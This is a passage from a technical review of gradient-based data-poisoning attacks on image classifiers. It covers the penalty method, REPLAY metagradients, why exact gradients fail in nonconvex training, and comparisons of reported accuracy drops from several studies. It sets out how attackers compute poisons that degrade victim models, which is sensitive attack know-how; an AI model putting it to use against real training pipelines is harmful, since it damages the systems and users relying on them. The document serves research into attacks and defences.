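Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, avoid both the inverse Hessian and the stored history. Applied to poisoning, their method treats the victim's final weights as something the attacker can choose, but charges a penalty if training wouldn't stop there. The attacker maximizes

J(w) − (ρ/2)‖g(w, z)‖²

over both the weights w and the poison z, alternating between the two and gradually raising ρ. As ρ grows, the penalty forces the training gradient g towards zero. The KKT attack of Koh and colleagues also looks for poison that makes the gradient zero, but it fixes the target weights in advance.

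The connection to the metagradient takes two lines. When the attacker has found the best w for the current z, the derivative with respect to w is zero, so dJ/dw = ρHg and therefore g = H⁻¹(dJ/dw)/ρ. The derivative of the objective with respect to z is −ρg · (∂g/∂z). Substituting for g gives

−(dJ/dw) H⁻¹ (∂g/∂z),

which is the implicit formula from the convex case, evaluated at the current w. The attacker never inverts H, and needs memory for only one set of weights, the poison and some working space.

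On four small test problems with ten inner steps per outer step, the penalty method took 53 to 63 seconds for 10,000 outer steps, and unrolling took 95 to 138. On two of the four, unrolling reached wrong answers with few inner steps and needed about 100 to find the right one. Mehra and Hamm also repeated the MNIST attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues on logistic regression. With 6% poison, test accuracy was 67.6% for the penalty method, 66.9% for implicit differentiation with an approximate inverse, 79% for the back-gradient attack, and 84.6% for random mislabelling. The back-gradient figure comes from the 2017 paper rather than a new run, so differences other than the gradient method may explain part of the gap.

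The inner problem in that test was convex. It was also convex in their other poisoning test, a targeted attack on the dog and fish images, because the victim retrained only the top layer of a frozen network. They did use the penalty method with full networks, but to find mislabelled training examples. With a quarter of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, it led to 79.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for approximate inversion and 82.9% for a network trained only on correctly labelled data. This shows that the method can handle millions of weights, but it doesn't test whether a poison would damage a victim who trains from scratch.

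There is reason to doubt it, because the theory assumes a unique solution and an invertible Hessian. Mehra and Hamm note that the method follows the optimistic rule when there are many solutions. Nothing in the penalty requires that the victim's training could reach the weights the method picks. Mehra and Hamm add a small multiple of the training loss to steer the search away from saddle points and maxima.

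### Replaying training

REPLAY, the algorithm of Engstrom and colleagues, computes the exact metagradient and saves memory by repeating parts of training. It relies on training being deterministic, so that the attacker can recover any state by restarting from an earlier saved one. Saving every second state, for instance, halves the storage and adds T/2 training steps.

REPLAY applies this idea at several levels. The user chooses a number k. With k = 27, the run of 19,683 steps works out neatly, because 19,683 is 27 × 27 × 27:

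1. Go through training and save only the starting state of each of 27 segments, which are 729 steps long.
2. Return to the start of the last segment, repeat it, and save the starting state of each of its 27 subsegments, which are 27 steps long.
3. Repeat the last subsegment and save all 27 of its states.
4. Run the reverse pass through those 27 steps, delete their states, and move to the subsegment before.

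The attacker holds at most 27 states at each of three levels at any moment, or 81 in total, which take up about 7 GB instead of 1.7 TB. REPLAY stores about k log_k(T) states. Each level repeats roughly one run's worth of steps, and Engstrom and colleagues put the total at 1 + log_k(T) training runs, which is four here. With k = 3, the attacker would need 27 states (2.4 GB) but ten runs. With k = 141, they would need 282 states (25 GB) and three runs.

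Saving some states and recomputing the rest is an old technique called checkpointing. Maclaurin and colleagues rejected it in 2015 because they expected it to take too much memory for large networks. Nesting the checkpoints makes memory grow with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so squaring the number of steps only doubles the storage.

Every repeated step must reproduce the original exactly, so the attacker has to fix the data order, the augmentation and every other source of randomness within a run. This doesn't restrict the victim, but it means each metagradient is specific to one seed.

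The reverse pass is also slower than ordinary training. It differentiates through a backward pass, and Engstrom and colleagues say this takes two to three times as many operations as the backward pass itself. Their implementation needs 32-bit numbers or a related format called TensorFloat-32, while large models often train faster with 16-bit numbers. Ordinary training also uses specialized software, such as FlashAttention for language models, that has no equivalent yet for differentiating through the backward pass.

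Engstrom and colleagues report metagradients for models with up to two billion parameters. In the larger experiments, though, they were choosing which examples to include, and they approximated an example's effect by adding it at a single late step. For one image-and-text model, this was step 2,800 of 3,125, so the reverse pass covered only the last 325 steps. For a two-billion-parameter language model, it covered only the last 150. A poisoned image usually appears in every epoch, so its full metagradient has to go back almost to the beginning. Their CIFAR-10 poisoning run was shorter than the example here. The paper gives its length as 12 epochs in one place and 18 in another, which is roughly 1,900 or 2,900 steps.

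### The attacker's total bill

As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so one metagradient with four training runs takes as much computation as five or six ordinary runs, not counting the slowdown from the number format. If a run takes one minute, as in the earlier example, the attacker gets all 3,072,000 slopes in about six minutes instead of nearly six years.

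The attacker has to repeat this computation after every change to the poison, so an attack with 500 outer steps would take about 50 hours. Adding more computers helps less than it would in a search over random candidates, because each step starts from the poison that the previous step produced.

Averaging over seeds doesn't have to multiply the computation. Maclaurin and colleagues used a different seed for each metagradient when they tuned learning rates, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single starting point. Engstrom and colleagues likewise use a new seed in each round of their poisoning attack. Each step follows the gradient for one seed, but over many steps the updates approximately follow the average gradient across seeds. This works like training on small random batches, and it can likewise fail if the gradients vary too much from one seed to the next.

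Older attacks needed even more training runs because they optimized one poisoned point at a time, a simplification Muñoz-González and colleagues adopted from earlier work. For their largest network, they made two passes over ten poisoned points, retraining the network as they improved each one. They also searched for a good step length at each stage to reduce the number of retrainings. With 1,000 poisoned images, two passes and 20 steps per image, an attacker would need 40,000 metagradients, which would take more than five months at six minutes each. One reverse pass gives the slopes for every poisoned image, so Engstrom and colleagues update all 1,000 together, and the number of training runs no longer grows with the number of images.

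Engstrom and colleagues expect that better engineering and smaller stand-in models could greatly reduce the compute needed to calculate metagradients. A smaller model helps a poisoner only if the poison made with it also works on the larger one.

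## Why can an exact gradient still be useless?

With enough computation, an attacker can get the exact metagradient of a whole training run. But the metagradient is only the slope of the validation loss at the current poison, and the attacker has to move the poison some distance to gain anything. If the slope changes sharply along the way, a move that should raise the loss can lower it instead.

### A product of one matrix per step

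With plain gradient descent, each step of the reverse pass multiplies the sensitivity *a* by I − ηH_t, where η is the learning rate and H_t is the Hessian at step t. Repeating this all the way back gives

a_1 = a_T (I − ηH_(T−1)) … (I − ηH_2)(I − ηH_1).

The first training step contributes −η a_1 (∂g/∂z) to the metagradient, so its contribution contains one matrix for every later step of the run.

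Suppose the model has a single weight and the curvature h stays constant. Each matrix is then the number 1 − ηh. The table shows what 100 steps with η = 0.1 do to a small change in the weight.

| Curvature | Factor per step | Factor after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 14,000 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 4 × 10¹⁷ in size |

With curvature 1, early nudges vanish, which is harmless because the contributions of the later steps still add up to the slope given by the convex formula. With no curvature, a nudge lasts forever, which is why the starting point mattered in the two-weight example. With negative curvature, training pushes the weight farther from a hilltop at every step. With curvature 25, each step overshoots the minimum and lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side.

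A nudge can't grow while the curvature is between 0 and 2/η (20 here), and the same holds for a model with many weights. With plain gradient descent, the metagradient can therefore explode only if training reaches points where the curvature in some direction is negative or above 2/η.

### Curvature during real training

On a loss with a constant curvature of 25, the training run itself would blow up, and the victim would lower the learning rate. But successful runs on neural networks usually don't stay below the curvature limit, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained networks on all the data at once and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction. The sharpness kept rising until it reached the limit, 2/η, then hovered at or just above it. From then on, the training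 loss went up and down from step to step but still fell in the long run.

The victim could avoid this only by training very slowly. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the limit, the victim would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with a learning rate of 0.16 took 329 steps.

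The metagradient doesn't necessarily explode when the sharpness hovers near the limit. With η = 0.1, a constant curvature of 20.1 multiplies a nudge by −1.01 per step, making it 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. But if the curvature alternates between 19 and 21, the factors are −0.9 and −1.1, so each pair of steps shrinks the nudge by 1%. The precise pattern also applies only when each training step uses all the data. With random batches, the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value, although high learning rates still steer training towards flatter regions.

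Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured the effect of the whole product. They trained a network with 4,810 weights on small images of handwritten digits and computed how nudging its initial weights changes its final weights. Training left nudges almost unchanged in about 3,000 directions, shrank them in about 750, and magnified them in about 500, in some cases by orders of magnitude. A poisoned image in the first batch also nudges the weights, so the rest of training acts on that nudge in the same way.

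The unchanged directions matter little to an attacker, because moving the trained weights along them had virtually no effect on predictions for test images. Moving the weights along the magnified directions had a noticeable effect, but the slope was less reliable there. In a typical unchanged direction, the final weights moved in proportion to the nudge across seven orders of magnitude. In the most magnified direction, they stopped doing so at a nudge size somewhere between 0.1 and 1.

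### From steep slopes to a jagged landscape

The earlier example of a jump between two valleys shows why this is a problem for the attacker. The model has a single weight w, which starts at 0 and has the training gradient (w − x)(w² − 1), where x is the poison. At x = 0, the weight starts on a hilltop with curvature −1. After 100 steps with η = 0.1, the exact slope dw/dx is about −13,800, so the attacker would expect raising x by 0.01 to change the final weight by −138. The weight actually changes by −1, because it slides into the valley at w = −1 and stays there.

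At x = 0.01, the exact slope is only about −0.001, so it misses the nearby jump just as the implicit formula did.

A deep network can have many such tipping points, and the final loss can then be a very jagged function of the poison. How far the attacker can trust the slope depends on how fast it changes. If J has slope s in the attacker's direction, and that slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, then a move of length d raises J by at least

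sd − ½βd².

This guarantees an increase only if d is less than 2s/β. The attacker can take shorter steps, but if the slope held only over a thousandth of a colour level, changing a pixel by one level would require a thousand metagradients.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, illustrate the problem with a wave on top of a shallow bowl:

0.1 sin(xw/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1.

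Increasing w makes the wave steeper but no taller. With w = 100 and x near 5, the wave's slope swings between −3.2 and 3.2, while the bowl's slope is 0.1. The exact slope of the whole curve therefore points the wrong way along the bowl at almost half of the x values in this region.

### Measurements on long calculations

Metz and colleagues looked for this behaviour in three systems. The closest to poisoning was a learned optimizer, a small neural network that computes another network's weight updates. They used it to train a two-layer network on a fixed batch of MNIST images, then varied the learned optimizer's parameters along one direction. After a few training steps, the average training loss was a smooth function of these parameters. After more steps, it was smooth in some regions and jagged in others, even though the calculation involved no randomness. This was partly a worst case,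 because they had picked the direction from ten candidates to show the instability. Many other random directions were flat.

In another experiment, Metz and colleagues simulated packing disks of two sizes into a box by moving them step by step towards lower energy, then differentiated the final energy with respect to the diameter of the smaller disks. From random starting positions, a small change in diameter could lead to a different packing, much as a small change in data can send a network to a different valley. The variance of the gradient grew quickly with the number of steps, although the energy averaged over many starting positions changed smoothly with the diameter. When the disks started close to a stable packing, small changes in diameter led to the same final packing, and earlier research had used gradients successfully in this setting.

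The third system was a simulated walking robot. Random choices by the robot's controller made the average performance smooth, but the variance of the gradients grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. When Metz and colleagues trained the controller by differentiating through 400 steps, it never learned anything useful, despite an extensive search over settings. Limiting the size of the gradients didn't help, while cutting the reverse pass into shorter pieces helped only within a narrow range of lengths.

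They also tested whether the product of step matrices was responsible. For one setting of the controller, many of these matrices' eigenvalues, the factors by which they stretch certain directions, were larger than 1, and the gradient exploded. They then shrank the controller's initial weights to a hundredth of their size, keeping the simulator and the number of steps the same. Many eigenvalues were now close to 1, and the gradient did not explode.

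Averaging over seeds often makes the landscape smooth, but the random error in an average of N gradients falls only in proportion to 1/√N. If individual gradients are typically 14,000 times as large as the slope of the average loss, the attacker needs about 200 million of them just to make the error as small as that slope. Metz and colleagues recommend methods that ignore the gradient and compare the loss at randomly perturbed settings. The variance of these methods doesn't explode in this way, but with three million pixel values they are as impractical as the blind search described earlier.

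Researchers often call such systems chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a review of differentiable physics simulators, reports that gradient-free methods can beat correctly computed gradients, but it describes the results of its own repeated-collision experiment as amplified sensitivity, not chaos. The same caution applies to neural networks. An attack can fail because training magnifies small changes a few thousand times, whether or not that growth would continue forever.

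### Making training smoother

Engstrom and colleagues ran into this problem when they used REPLAY on ordinary training routines. The metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimization. They concluded that the landscape wasn't smooth enough and looked for changes to the training routine that would smooth the landscape.

Metasmoothness is a measure for comparing training routines. It requires three training runs with the same seed: one on the original data, one with the data shifted by h in some direction, and one with the data shifted by 2h in the same direction. Subtracting the final weights of each run from those of the next gives two changes for each weight. A weight scores +1 if its two changes have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. Metasmoothness is the average of these scores, weighted by the size of each weight's first change, so it ranges from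 −1 to 1.

Suppose a model has three weights. The first shift changes them by 6, 3 and 1, and the second by 5, −2 and 1. The second weight reverses direction, so metasmoothness is (6 − 3 + 1)/10, or 0.4.

Engstrom and colleagues measured this for many versions of ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. Three changes consistently raised it:

- making the layers wider
- placing batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard range, before the activation functions instead of after them
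- scaling down the network's outputs

These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. Engstrom and colleagues then used metagradients to raise the validation loss, which is also a poisoner's goal. This worked better in the smoother versions, and they used smoothed training for their poisoning attack. The comparison covers one type of network on one dataset, so the measure may be less reliable elsewhere.

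Metasmoothness also misses some problems, because it detects changes that reverse direction but not changes that keep their direction and vary wildly in size. In the two-valley example, moving x from −0.01 to 0.01 takes the final weight from about 1 to about −1, and moving x on to 0.03 brings the weight very slightly closer to −1. Both changes are negative, so metasmoothness is 1, its highest value, even though the weight jumped abruptly in the first step and barely moved in the second.

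Metz and colleagues had already listed switching to a better-behaved system as one possible remedy, though they noted that whether it solves the problem depends on the goal. Someone building a language model can choose an architecture that is easier to optimize, but someone simulating a robot still needs realistic physics. A poisoner is in between because they can smooth the surrogate's training but usually can't choose how the victim trains.

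Other work confirms that exact gradients through a complete training run can be very informative when training is smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) uses REPLAY to compute the exact influence of each training example, but only for smooth training algorithms. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), it predicts the effect of removing some training data almost perfectly.

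### Numerical error, kinks, long runs or nonconvexity?

Numerical error is the easiest explanation to check. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 86 million parameters to do arithmetic and used MAGIC to score every block of training text. The gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step during the reverse pass. Over all 30,518 steps, growth of 0.45% per step multiplies a number by about 3 × 10⁵⁹, far more than the largest number the common 32-bit format can hold, about 3 × 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

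Lee and colleagues then repeated the same training run but limited the size of the gradient in the reverse pass, which made every score finite. They tested the scores by removing groups of blocks, retraining, and computing the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss. With 12 removals per seed, the correlation was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, both close to chance. Avoiding overflow therefore isn't enough to make the scores useful, although this is an imperfect test of the exact gradient because limiting its size also distorts it. The walking robot's gradients also exploded even though Metz and colleagues used 64-bit numbers, so overflow looks more like a result of the problem than its cause.

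Non-smooth operations can do harm, but they are unlikely to be the main problem. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so it has a kink at zero. A tiny change in the data can push an input across the kink at some training step and make the training gradient jump. The final weights then jump too, and a slope taken between two jumps doesn't account for them, just as it didn't for the support vector machine. However, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness also rose to the stability limit in networks with smooth activation functions, and the three changes that made ResNet-9 smoother leave any kinks in place.

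The length of training matters. Lee and colleagues got much better results when they started from a saved model and scored only a short stretch of further training. On a larger, 152-million-parameter model, the median correlation was at least 0.86 in all four stretches of 100 steps, and at least 0.99 in three of them. On the smaller model, extending a stretch to 400 steps lowered the correlation to −0.08. But the longer stretches also used smaller batches, so length may not explain the whole drop.

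*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) studied approximate methods rather than MAGIC, and identified the learning rate and the length of training as the two factors that govern the methods' own error. Both appear in the formula (1 − ηh)^T, as η and T. But a longer run produces growth only if 1 − ηh already exceeds 1 in magnitude. On a strongly convex loss with a suitable learning rate, a longer run makes the metagradient more accurate.

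Splitting training into short segments is one way to limit this growth. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) differentiates over segments instead of whole runs to help extend metagradient descent to larger models and datasets. A poisoner who does this faces the problem of short horizons again.

Nonconvexity is the best candidate for the source of the growth. Belrose and Scherlis attribute the magnified directions in their network to it, because gradient descent on a convex loss can't magnify a nudge if the learning rate is stable. But networks often train at the edge of stability, where curvature above 2/η can magnify nudges even if no direction curves downward. Momentum, which they used, can also magnify nudges temporarily on a convex loss.

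Whether the metagradient is useful seems to depend on how often training passes through regions with negative or very high curvature, and on how many steps the effects build up over. Nonconvexity alone doesn't make it useless, because the smoothed versions of ResNet-9 are nonconvex too. Two of the successful design changes fit the curvature explanation. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises less in wider networks. Scaling down the outputs also reduces curvature. With a squared loss, for example, halving the outputs at the same weights divides the Gauss-Newton matrix by four. These arguments are indirect, and measuring the step matrices before and after each change would be a better test.

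Smoothing may also be harder for other models and optimizers. Lee and colleagues tried to stabilize the 86-million-parameter model by increasing the small constant that the Adam optimizer adds to the typical size of the gradient before dividing by it. The original model solved 189 of 200 test problems, but the stabilized one solved none.

Theory doesn't yet explain when a network will be metasmooth. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) uses metagradients to train a model that generates training data, and its proofs assume a form of metasmoothness. They also assume that the loss is convex, which is known to be false for deep networks.

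## How much damage have these attacks done to neural networks?

In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to poison a deep network while accounting for changes in every layer. Koh and Liang had attacked a deep image network shortly before, but they retrained only its top layer. Muñoz-González and colleagues used the back-gradient algorithm to attack a convolutional network (a type that slides small filters across an image) with more than 450,000 weights.

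The training set contained 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, plus ten poisons, just under 1% of the total. Over five random splits of the data, the poisons raised the network's error slightly, but not significantly. With the same data and number of poisons, logistic regression's error rose from 2% to 4.3%.

One possible reason for the difference is that the attack barely changed the appearance of the images it used to poison the network. The poisons computed for logistic regression were visibly altered, while those for the network looked just like the original digits, apart from their wrong labels. The network therefore trained on almost ordinary mislabelled digits, and randomly mislabelled digits had no substantial effect on it either. Muñoz-González and colleagues compare the poisons to adversarial examples, images that fool a trained network through changes too small to see.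 It's also possible that following the gradient never helped the attacker find effective poisons.

Poisoning did more damage to smaller networks. When a network with ten hidden units was trained on only 100 emails, up to 20 poisons raised its error to as much as 25%, compared with 30% for the linear spam filters. When the task was recognizing ransomware, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models. A nonconvex loss alone therefore doesn't protect a model from poisoning.

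### The same attacks on all of MNIST

Lu and colleagues tested the back-gradient attack and several others on all ten digits. They kept 42,000 images for training and 18,000 for validation, and allowed poison equal to 3% of the training set, or 1,260 images. They attacked logistic regression, a three-layer network and a convolutional network, which had test accuracies of 92.35%, 98.04% and 99.13% without poison.

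The table shows the accuracy drop in percentage points, followed by the time the attack took. A negative drop means that accuracy rose.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Min-max | 2.55 (0.7 hours) | −0.03 (13 hours) | −0.42 (63 hours) |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 (19 hours) | 0.22 (73 hours) | 0.06 (246 hours) |
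| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27 hours) | 0.37 (239 hours) | 0.09 (2,153 hours) |
| Total gradient descent ascent | 2.79 (1.1 hours) | 1.50 (15 hours) | 1.11 (75 hours) |

After the back-gradient attack ran for 90 days, the convolutional network's accuracy was only about 0.1 percentage points lower. That is about ten of the 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance variation between training runs. The reported drop is 0.09 points, although the reported accuracies differ by 0.11. The improved min-max attack has a similar discrepancy, with a reported drop of 0.06 points and a difference of 0.08.

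Most of that time was spent optimizing poisons one after another. If the work was spread evenly over 1,260 poisons, each took about 77 seconds against logistic regression and 1.7 hours against the convolutional network.

The min-max attack was much faster but failed for a different reason. It solves the merged, single-loss problem, which rewards poisons the model can't fit. The convolutional network's error fell from 0.87% to 0.45%. The poisons may have worked as useful extra training data, though Lu and colleagues don't investigate why the error fell.

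### The missing target

The improved min-max attack is meant to correct this by accepting only poisons that have a low loss under a set of target weights. These are the badly performing "decoy" weights that the KKT attack also needs. For linear models, Koh and colleagues found target weights by training on more mislabelled data than the attacker could insert.

This recipe doesn't produce a bad network. Lu and colleagues added mislabelled images until they made up half of the training set. Accuracy fell by 0.10 points for the three-layer network and 0.07 for the convolutional one. An attacker who used the resulting weights as a target would steer the victim towards another good model.

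A network can learn from data in which half the labels are wrong if the false labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. Images of a 1 then carry the label 1 half of the time and each other label less than 6% of the time, so a network that predicts the most common label for such images will still be right.

Networks can tolerate wrong labels on half of their data only if the mistakes are scattered. For their 3% attack, Lu and colleagues changed each label y to 10 − y, which turns every mislabelled 1 into a 9 and leaves the 5s correct. If they had used that rule on a second copy of the whole training set, the network could not have told 1s from 9s, so they presumably scattered the labels in the larger test. The result therefore doesn't show that networks could survive any attack on half of their data.

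An attacker who found a bad target would still need the victim's training to end there. With a strictly convex loss, training must end at the one point where the gradient is zero. A network's loss has many such points, so even if the attacker makes the gradient zero at the target, training may end at another. Gradient canceling, a later attack by the same group, gets a bad target by directly corrupting a trained network's weights, but the victim's training may still end elsewhere.

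### Total gradient descent ascent

The last attack in the table is the one that Lu and colleagues designed themselves. It keeps the correct bilevel objective and alternates between two updates:

1. The attacker takes one step to raise the validation loss, using the implicit formula at the surrogate model's current weights. Conjugate gradients supply the product with the inverse Hessian.
2. The surrogate takes 20 ordinary gradient steps on the clean and poisoned data, continuing from its current weights.

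This goes on for 200 epochs. Lu and colleagues then train a new model from scratch on the clean data and the finished poison, and measure its test accuracy.

The attacker adjusts the weights of a second network, the generator, rather than the pixels themselves. The generator takes an image and its label and returns an altered image. Each update to its weights changes all of the poisons together, so the running time no longer grows with the number of poisons. Before the attack, the generator learns to reproduce real images, which gives the attacker natural-looking poisons to start from. The labels never change, which makes this a clean-label attack.

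The attack lowered accuracy by 1.50 points for the three-layer network and 1.11 for the convolutional network, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01 across three runs. It did more damage on CIFAR-10, where it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by 5.54 points, from 94.95% to 89.41%, and that of a smaller convolutional network by 4.29, from 69.44% to 65.15%. The ResNet-18 attack took 162 hours even with eight graphics processors, each working on its own part of the data. Lu and colleagues did not run the back-gradient attack on CIFAR-10 because it would have taken too long.

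MetaPoison, a targeted method adapted for comparison, lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 2.05 points. For the smaller network, the paper reports a drop of 1.13 points, but the accuracies it lists, 69.44% and 68.14%, differ by 1.30. Using 1.30 instead doesn't change the ranking.

Lu and colleagues' attack, total gradient descent ascent, did about ten times as much damage to the convolutional network as the back-gradient attack. It's surprising that total gradient descent ascent works at all, because it relies on the formula behind influence functions, which Lu and colleagues describe as inaccurate for neural networks.

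The two attacks also differ in how many poisons they optimize together, how they choose labels and where they start, so this doesn't mean that the implicit formula gives better gradients than unrolling. The variants in the next table, all tested on MNIST, show how much such choices can matter. Each entry is an accuracy drop in points.

| Variant | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
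|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Generator not trained on real images first | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Attacker maximizes the victim's training loss | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Defender moves first | 2.56 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| Surrogate never retrained | 0.05 | 0.02 | not tested |
| 20 attacker steps for each surrogate step | 3.06 | 1.71 | not tested |

Without its initial training, the generator did little damage even to logistic regression, a convex model that other attacks had harmed easily. A poor starting point can therefore ruin an attack even when the victim model is convex. Replacing the objective with the victim's training loss removed the attack's effect entirely. The attack also did almost nothing when the surrogate was never retrained, because the poison then couldn't change the surrogate.

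Taking more attacker steps did more damage but needed ten times as much computation as the standard attack. The method can therefore do more damage than the headline figures show, even at the same budget.

Simple filters also did little to reduce the damage. When the victim discarded the 3% of training points with the highest loss, the convolutional network's drop shrank only from 1.11 to 1.10 points. Discarding the points with the highest estimated influence gave the same result. Sever, a defence that removes points whose gradients are outliers, reduced the drop to 0.98 points.

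### What "cold start" means in these experiments

An attack that continues from the surrogate's current weights may have the same problem that Vicol and colleagues found in dataset distillation, where warm starts produced images that were nearly worthless for training a new model. To test this, Lu and colleagues compared their standard attack with what they call a cold start.

The cold start did less damage than the warm start to all three victim models. Accuracy fell by 1.27 points instead of 1.50 for the three-layer network and by 0.80 instead of 1.11 for the convolutional network. For logistic regression, the paper reports a drop of 2.41 points instead of 2.79, though the accuracies imply 2.51. Lu and colleagues conclude that warm starts are better for indiscriminate poisoning.

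But their cold start doesn't begin with fresh random weights. It goes back to the weights of a model already trained on clean data. If w_pre are those weights, the published update is

w ← w_pre − β ∇f(w),

where f is the training loss on the clean and poisoned data and β is the step size. Taken literally, this keeps the surrogate within a single training step of the clean model. The standard attack, by contrast, lets the surrogate move farther away as it adapts to the poison over many steps. The cold-start surrogate may have done worse simply because it had no time to react.

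We therefore can't learn much from the comparison about retraining from scratch after each change to the poison, which would require thousands of training runs. The final test is more useful because the victim does start from scratch. The poisons lowered its accuracy, so they didn't become worthless as the distilled images did. One likely reason is that about 97% of the data was clean and stayed fixed throughout.

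### Replacing 1,000 images

Engstrom and colleagues reported much greater damage in 2025. They divided CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images, and let the attacker control 1,000 of the training images. The victim model, a ResNet-9 trained with the smoothed routine described earlier, reached 92.4% accuracy on clean data.

The poisons began as the original 1,000 images with their correct labels. In each round, the attacker trained a new model, then ran REPLAY to compute how the loss on a batch of validation images depended on every poisoned pixel and label. The attacker used only the sign of each gradient, moving every value by the same amount in the direction that would increase the loss.

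The optimizer could also change the labels gradually, because Engstrom and colleagues represent each label as a set of ten probabilities. For example, a poisoned picture of a cat might be labelled 60% truck and 40% cat. Each image in an ordinary dataset has one label, so an attacker who can only upload pictures to a website may not have this option.

The poison lowered test accuracy by 14.4 points, to 78%. For comparison, Engstrom and colleagues cite 83% for a single-layer network trained on clean CIFAR-10. Gradient canceling, which they considered the strongest earlier attack, lowered accuracy by less than one point in the same experiment. It had done better in its original paper, and they attribute the difference to their requirement that the poisons be valid images.

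The paper's claim to improve on earlier attacks by "an order of magnitude" is based on this comparison. The claim is fair for gradient canceling under these rules, but compared with the 5.54 points from 2022, the improvement would look more like a factor of 2.6. Neither ratio shows how the 2022 attack would have done against the smoothed ResNet-9, since Engstrom and colleagues didn't test it there.

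### Why the reported drops aren't comparable

The 2022 and 2025 experiments used the same dataset and similar budgets, but almost everything else was different:

| | Lu and colleagues | Engstrom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | ResNet-18 | ResNet-9 with smoothed training |
| Length of training | 100 epochs | 12 or 18 epochs |
| Poison | 1,050 images added to 35,000 clean ones | 1,000 of 40,000 images replaced |
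| Poison's share of final data | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Labels | Always correct | Optimized together with the pixels |
| Pixels | No explicit limit on changes | Must stay in the legal range |
| Accuracy before and after | 94.95% and 89.41% | 92.4% and 78% |

Some of these differences favour the later attack. Choosing labels gives the attacker more options. Smoothed training makes the metagradient more useful and may also make the victim easier to damage. But the attacker also has a slightly smaller budget and can't use impossible pixel values. We can't just add up these effects, because they may interact. For instance, a label that is useless with an ordinary image may be very harmful with an optimized one.

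Whether the attacker adds or replaces images probably matters less. Replacing 1,000 images still leaves the victim with 39,000 clean ones. The choice of denominator matters when the budget is large. Lu and colleagues define the budget relative to the clean data, so their 100% budget means half of the final data is poisoned.

Which model an attack damages more can depend on whether we measure the increase in error in percentage points or relative to the original error. On MNIST, total gradient descent ascent raised logistic regression's error from 7.65% to 10.44% and the convolutional network's from 0.87% to 1.98%. Logistic regression's increase was larger in percentage points (2.79 versus 1.11), but its error grew by about a third, while the convolutional network's more than doubled. Someone who reads millions of handwritten cheques might care more about the relative increase. In relative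 terms, the 2025 attack nearly tripled the victim's error, from 7.6% to 22%.

Some researchers have reported far larger drops in network accuracy by changing the problem. In *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017) lowered a small network's accuracy on MNIST from 96.82% to 8.84%, which is no better than guessing, and another network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.20% to 20.51%. They used one poisoned image at a time.

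Their victim had already finished training, and the attacker knew its exact weights. The network then updated on the poisoned image alone, with no clean images to offset its effect. In one of their MNIST tests, a single mislabelled image reduced accuracy to about 70% before any optimization, so the update must have changed the weights by a lot.

The attack is relevant to systems that keep learning from whatever users send them, if they accept such large updates. We can't infer from it what one poisoned image among 40,000 would do in a full training run. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that regular retraining could weaken the effect.

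The setup did let them avoid second derivatives. Their first method changed each pixel slightly, updated the network and measured the loss, much like the blind search that is impractical for a full training run. On CIFAR-10, this took up to 57 minutes to make one poison. Their second method trained a generator instead and produced a similar result in about 14 seconds. Lu and colleagues later used a generator too, but for a much harder problem.

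### Weak attacks or robust networks?

A failed attack can mean that no harmful poison exists within the budget or that the attacker couldn't find one. For linear models, Steinhardt's upper bound can sometimes show that none exists. The experiments on neural networks include no such bound, so each drop in accuracy shows only that at least that much damage was possible.

Training set size explains part of the contrast between early successes and later failures. Lu and colleagues trained models to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, using training sets of various sizes and always adding 3% poison. Both the original attack on support vector machines and the back-gradient attack became less effective as the sets grew. This is probably because a small training set leaves many combinations of features almost unconstrained, so the attacker can influence them with only a few points. With a small set,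 it is also easy to overlook how much computation it takes to optimize poisons one by one, since 3% of 100 images is only three.

Small training sets therefore made early attacks, such as the one on 100 emails, look more effective. They don't explain why the 2017 attack on a convolutional network failed. That network had only 1,000 training images, which should have made it easier to poison, although the attack used only ten poisoned images.

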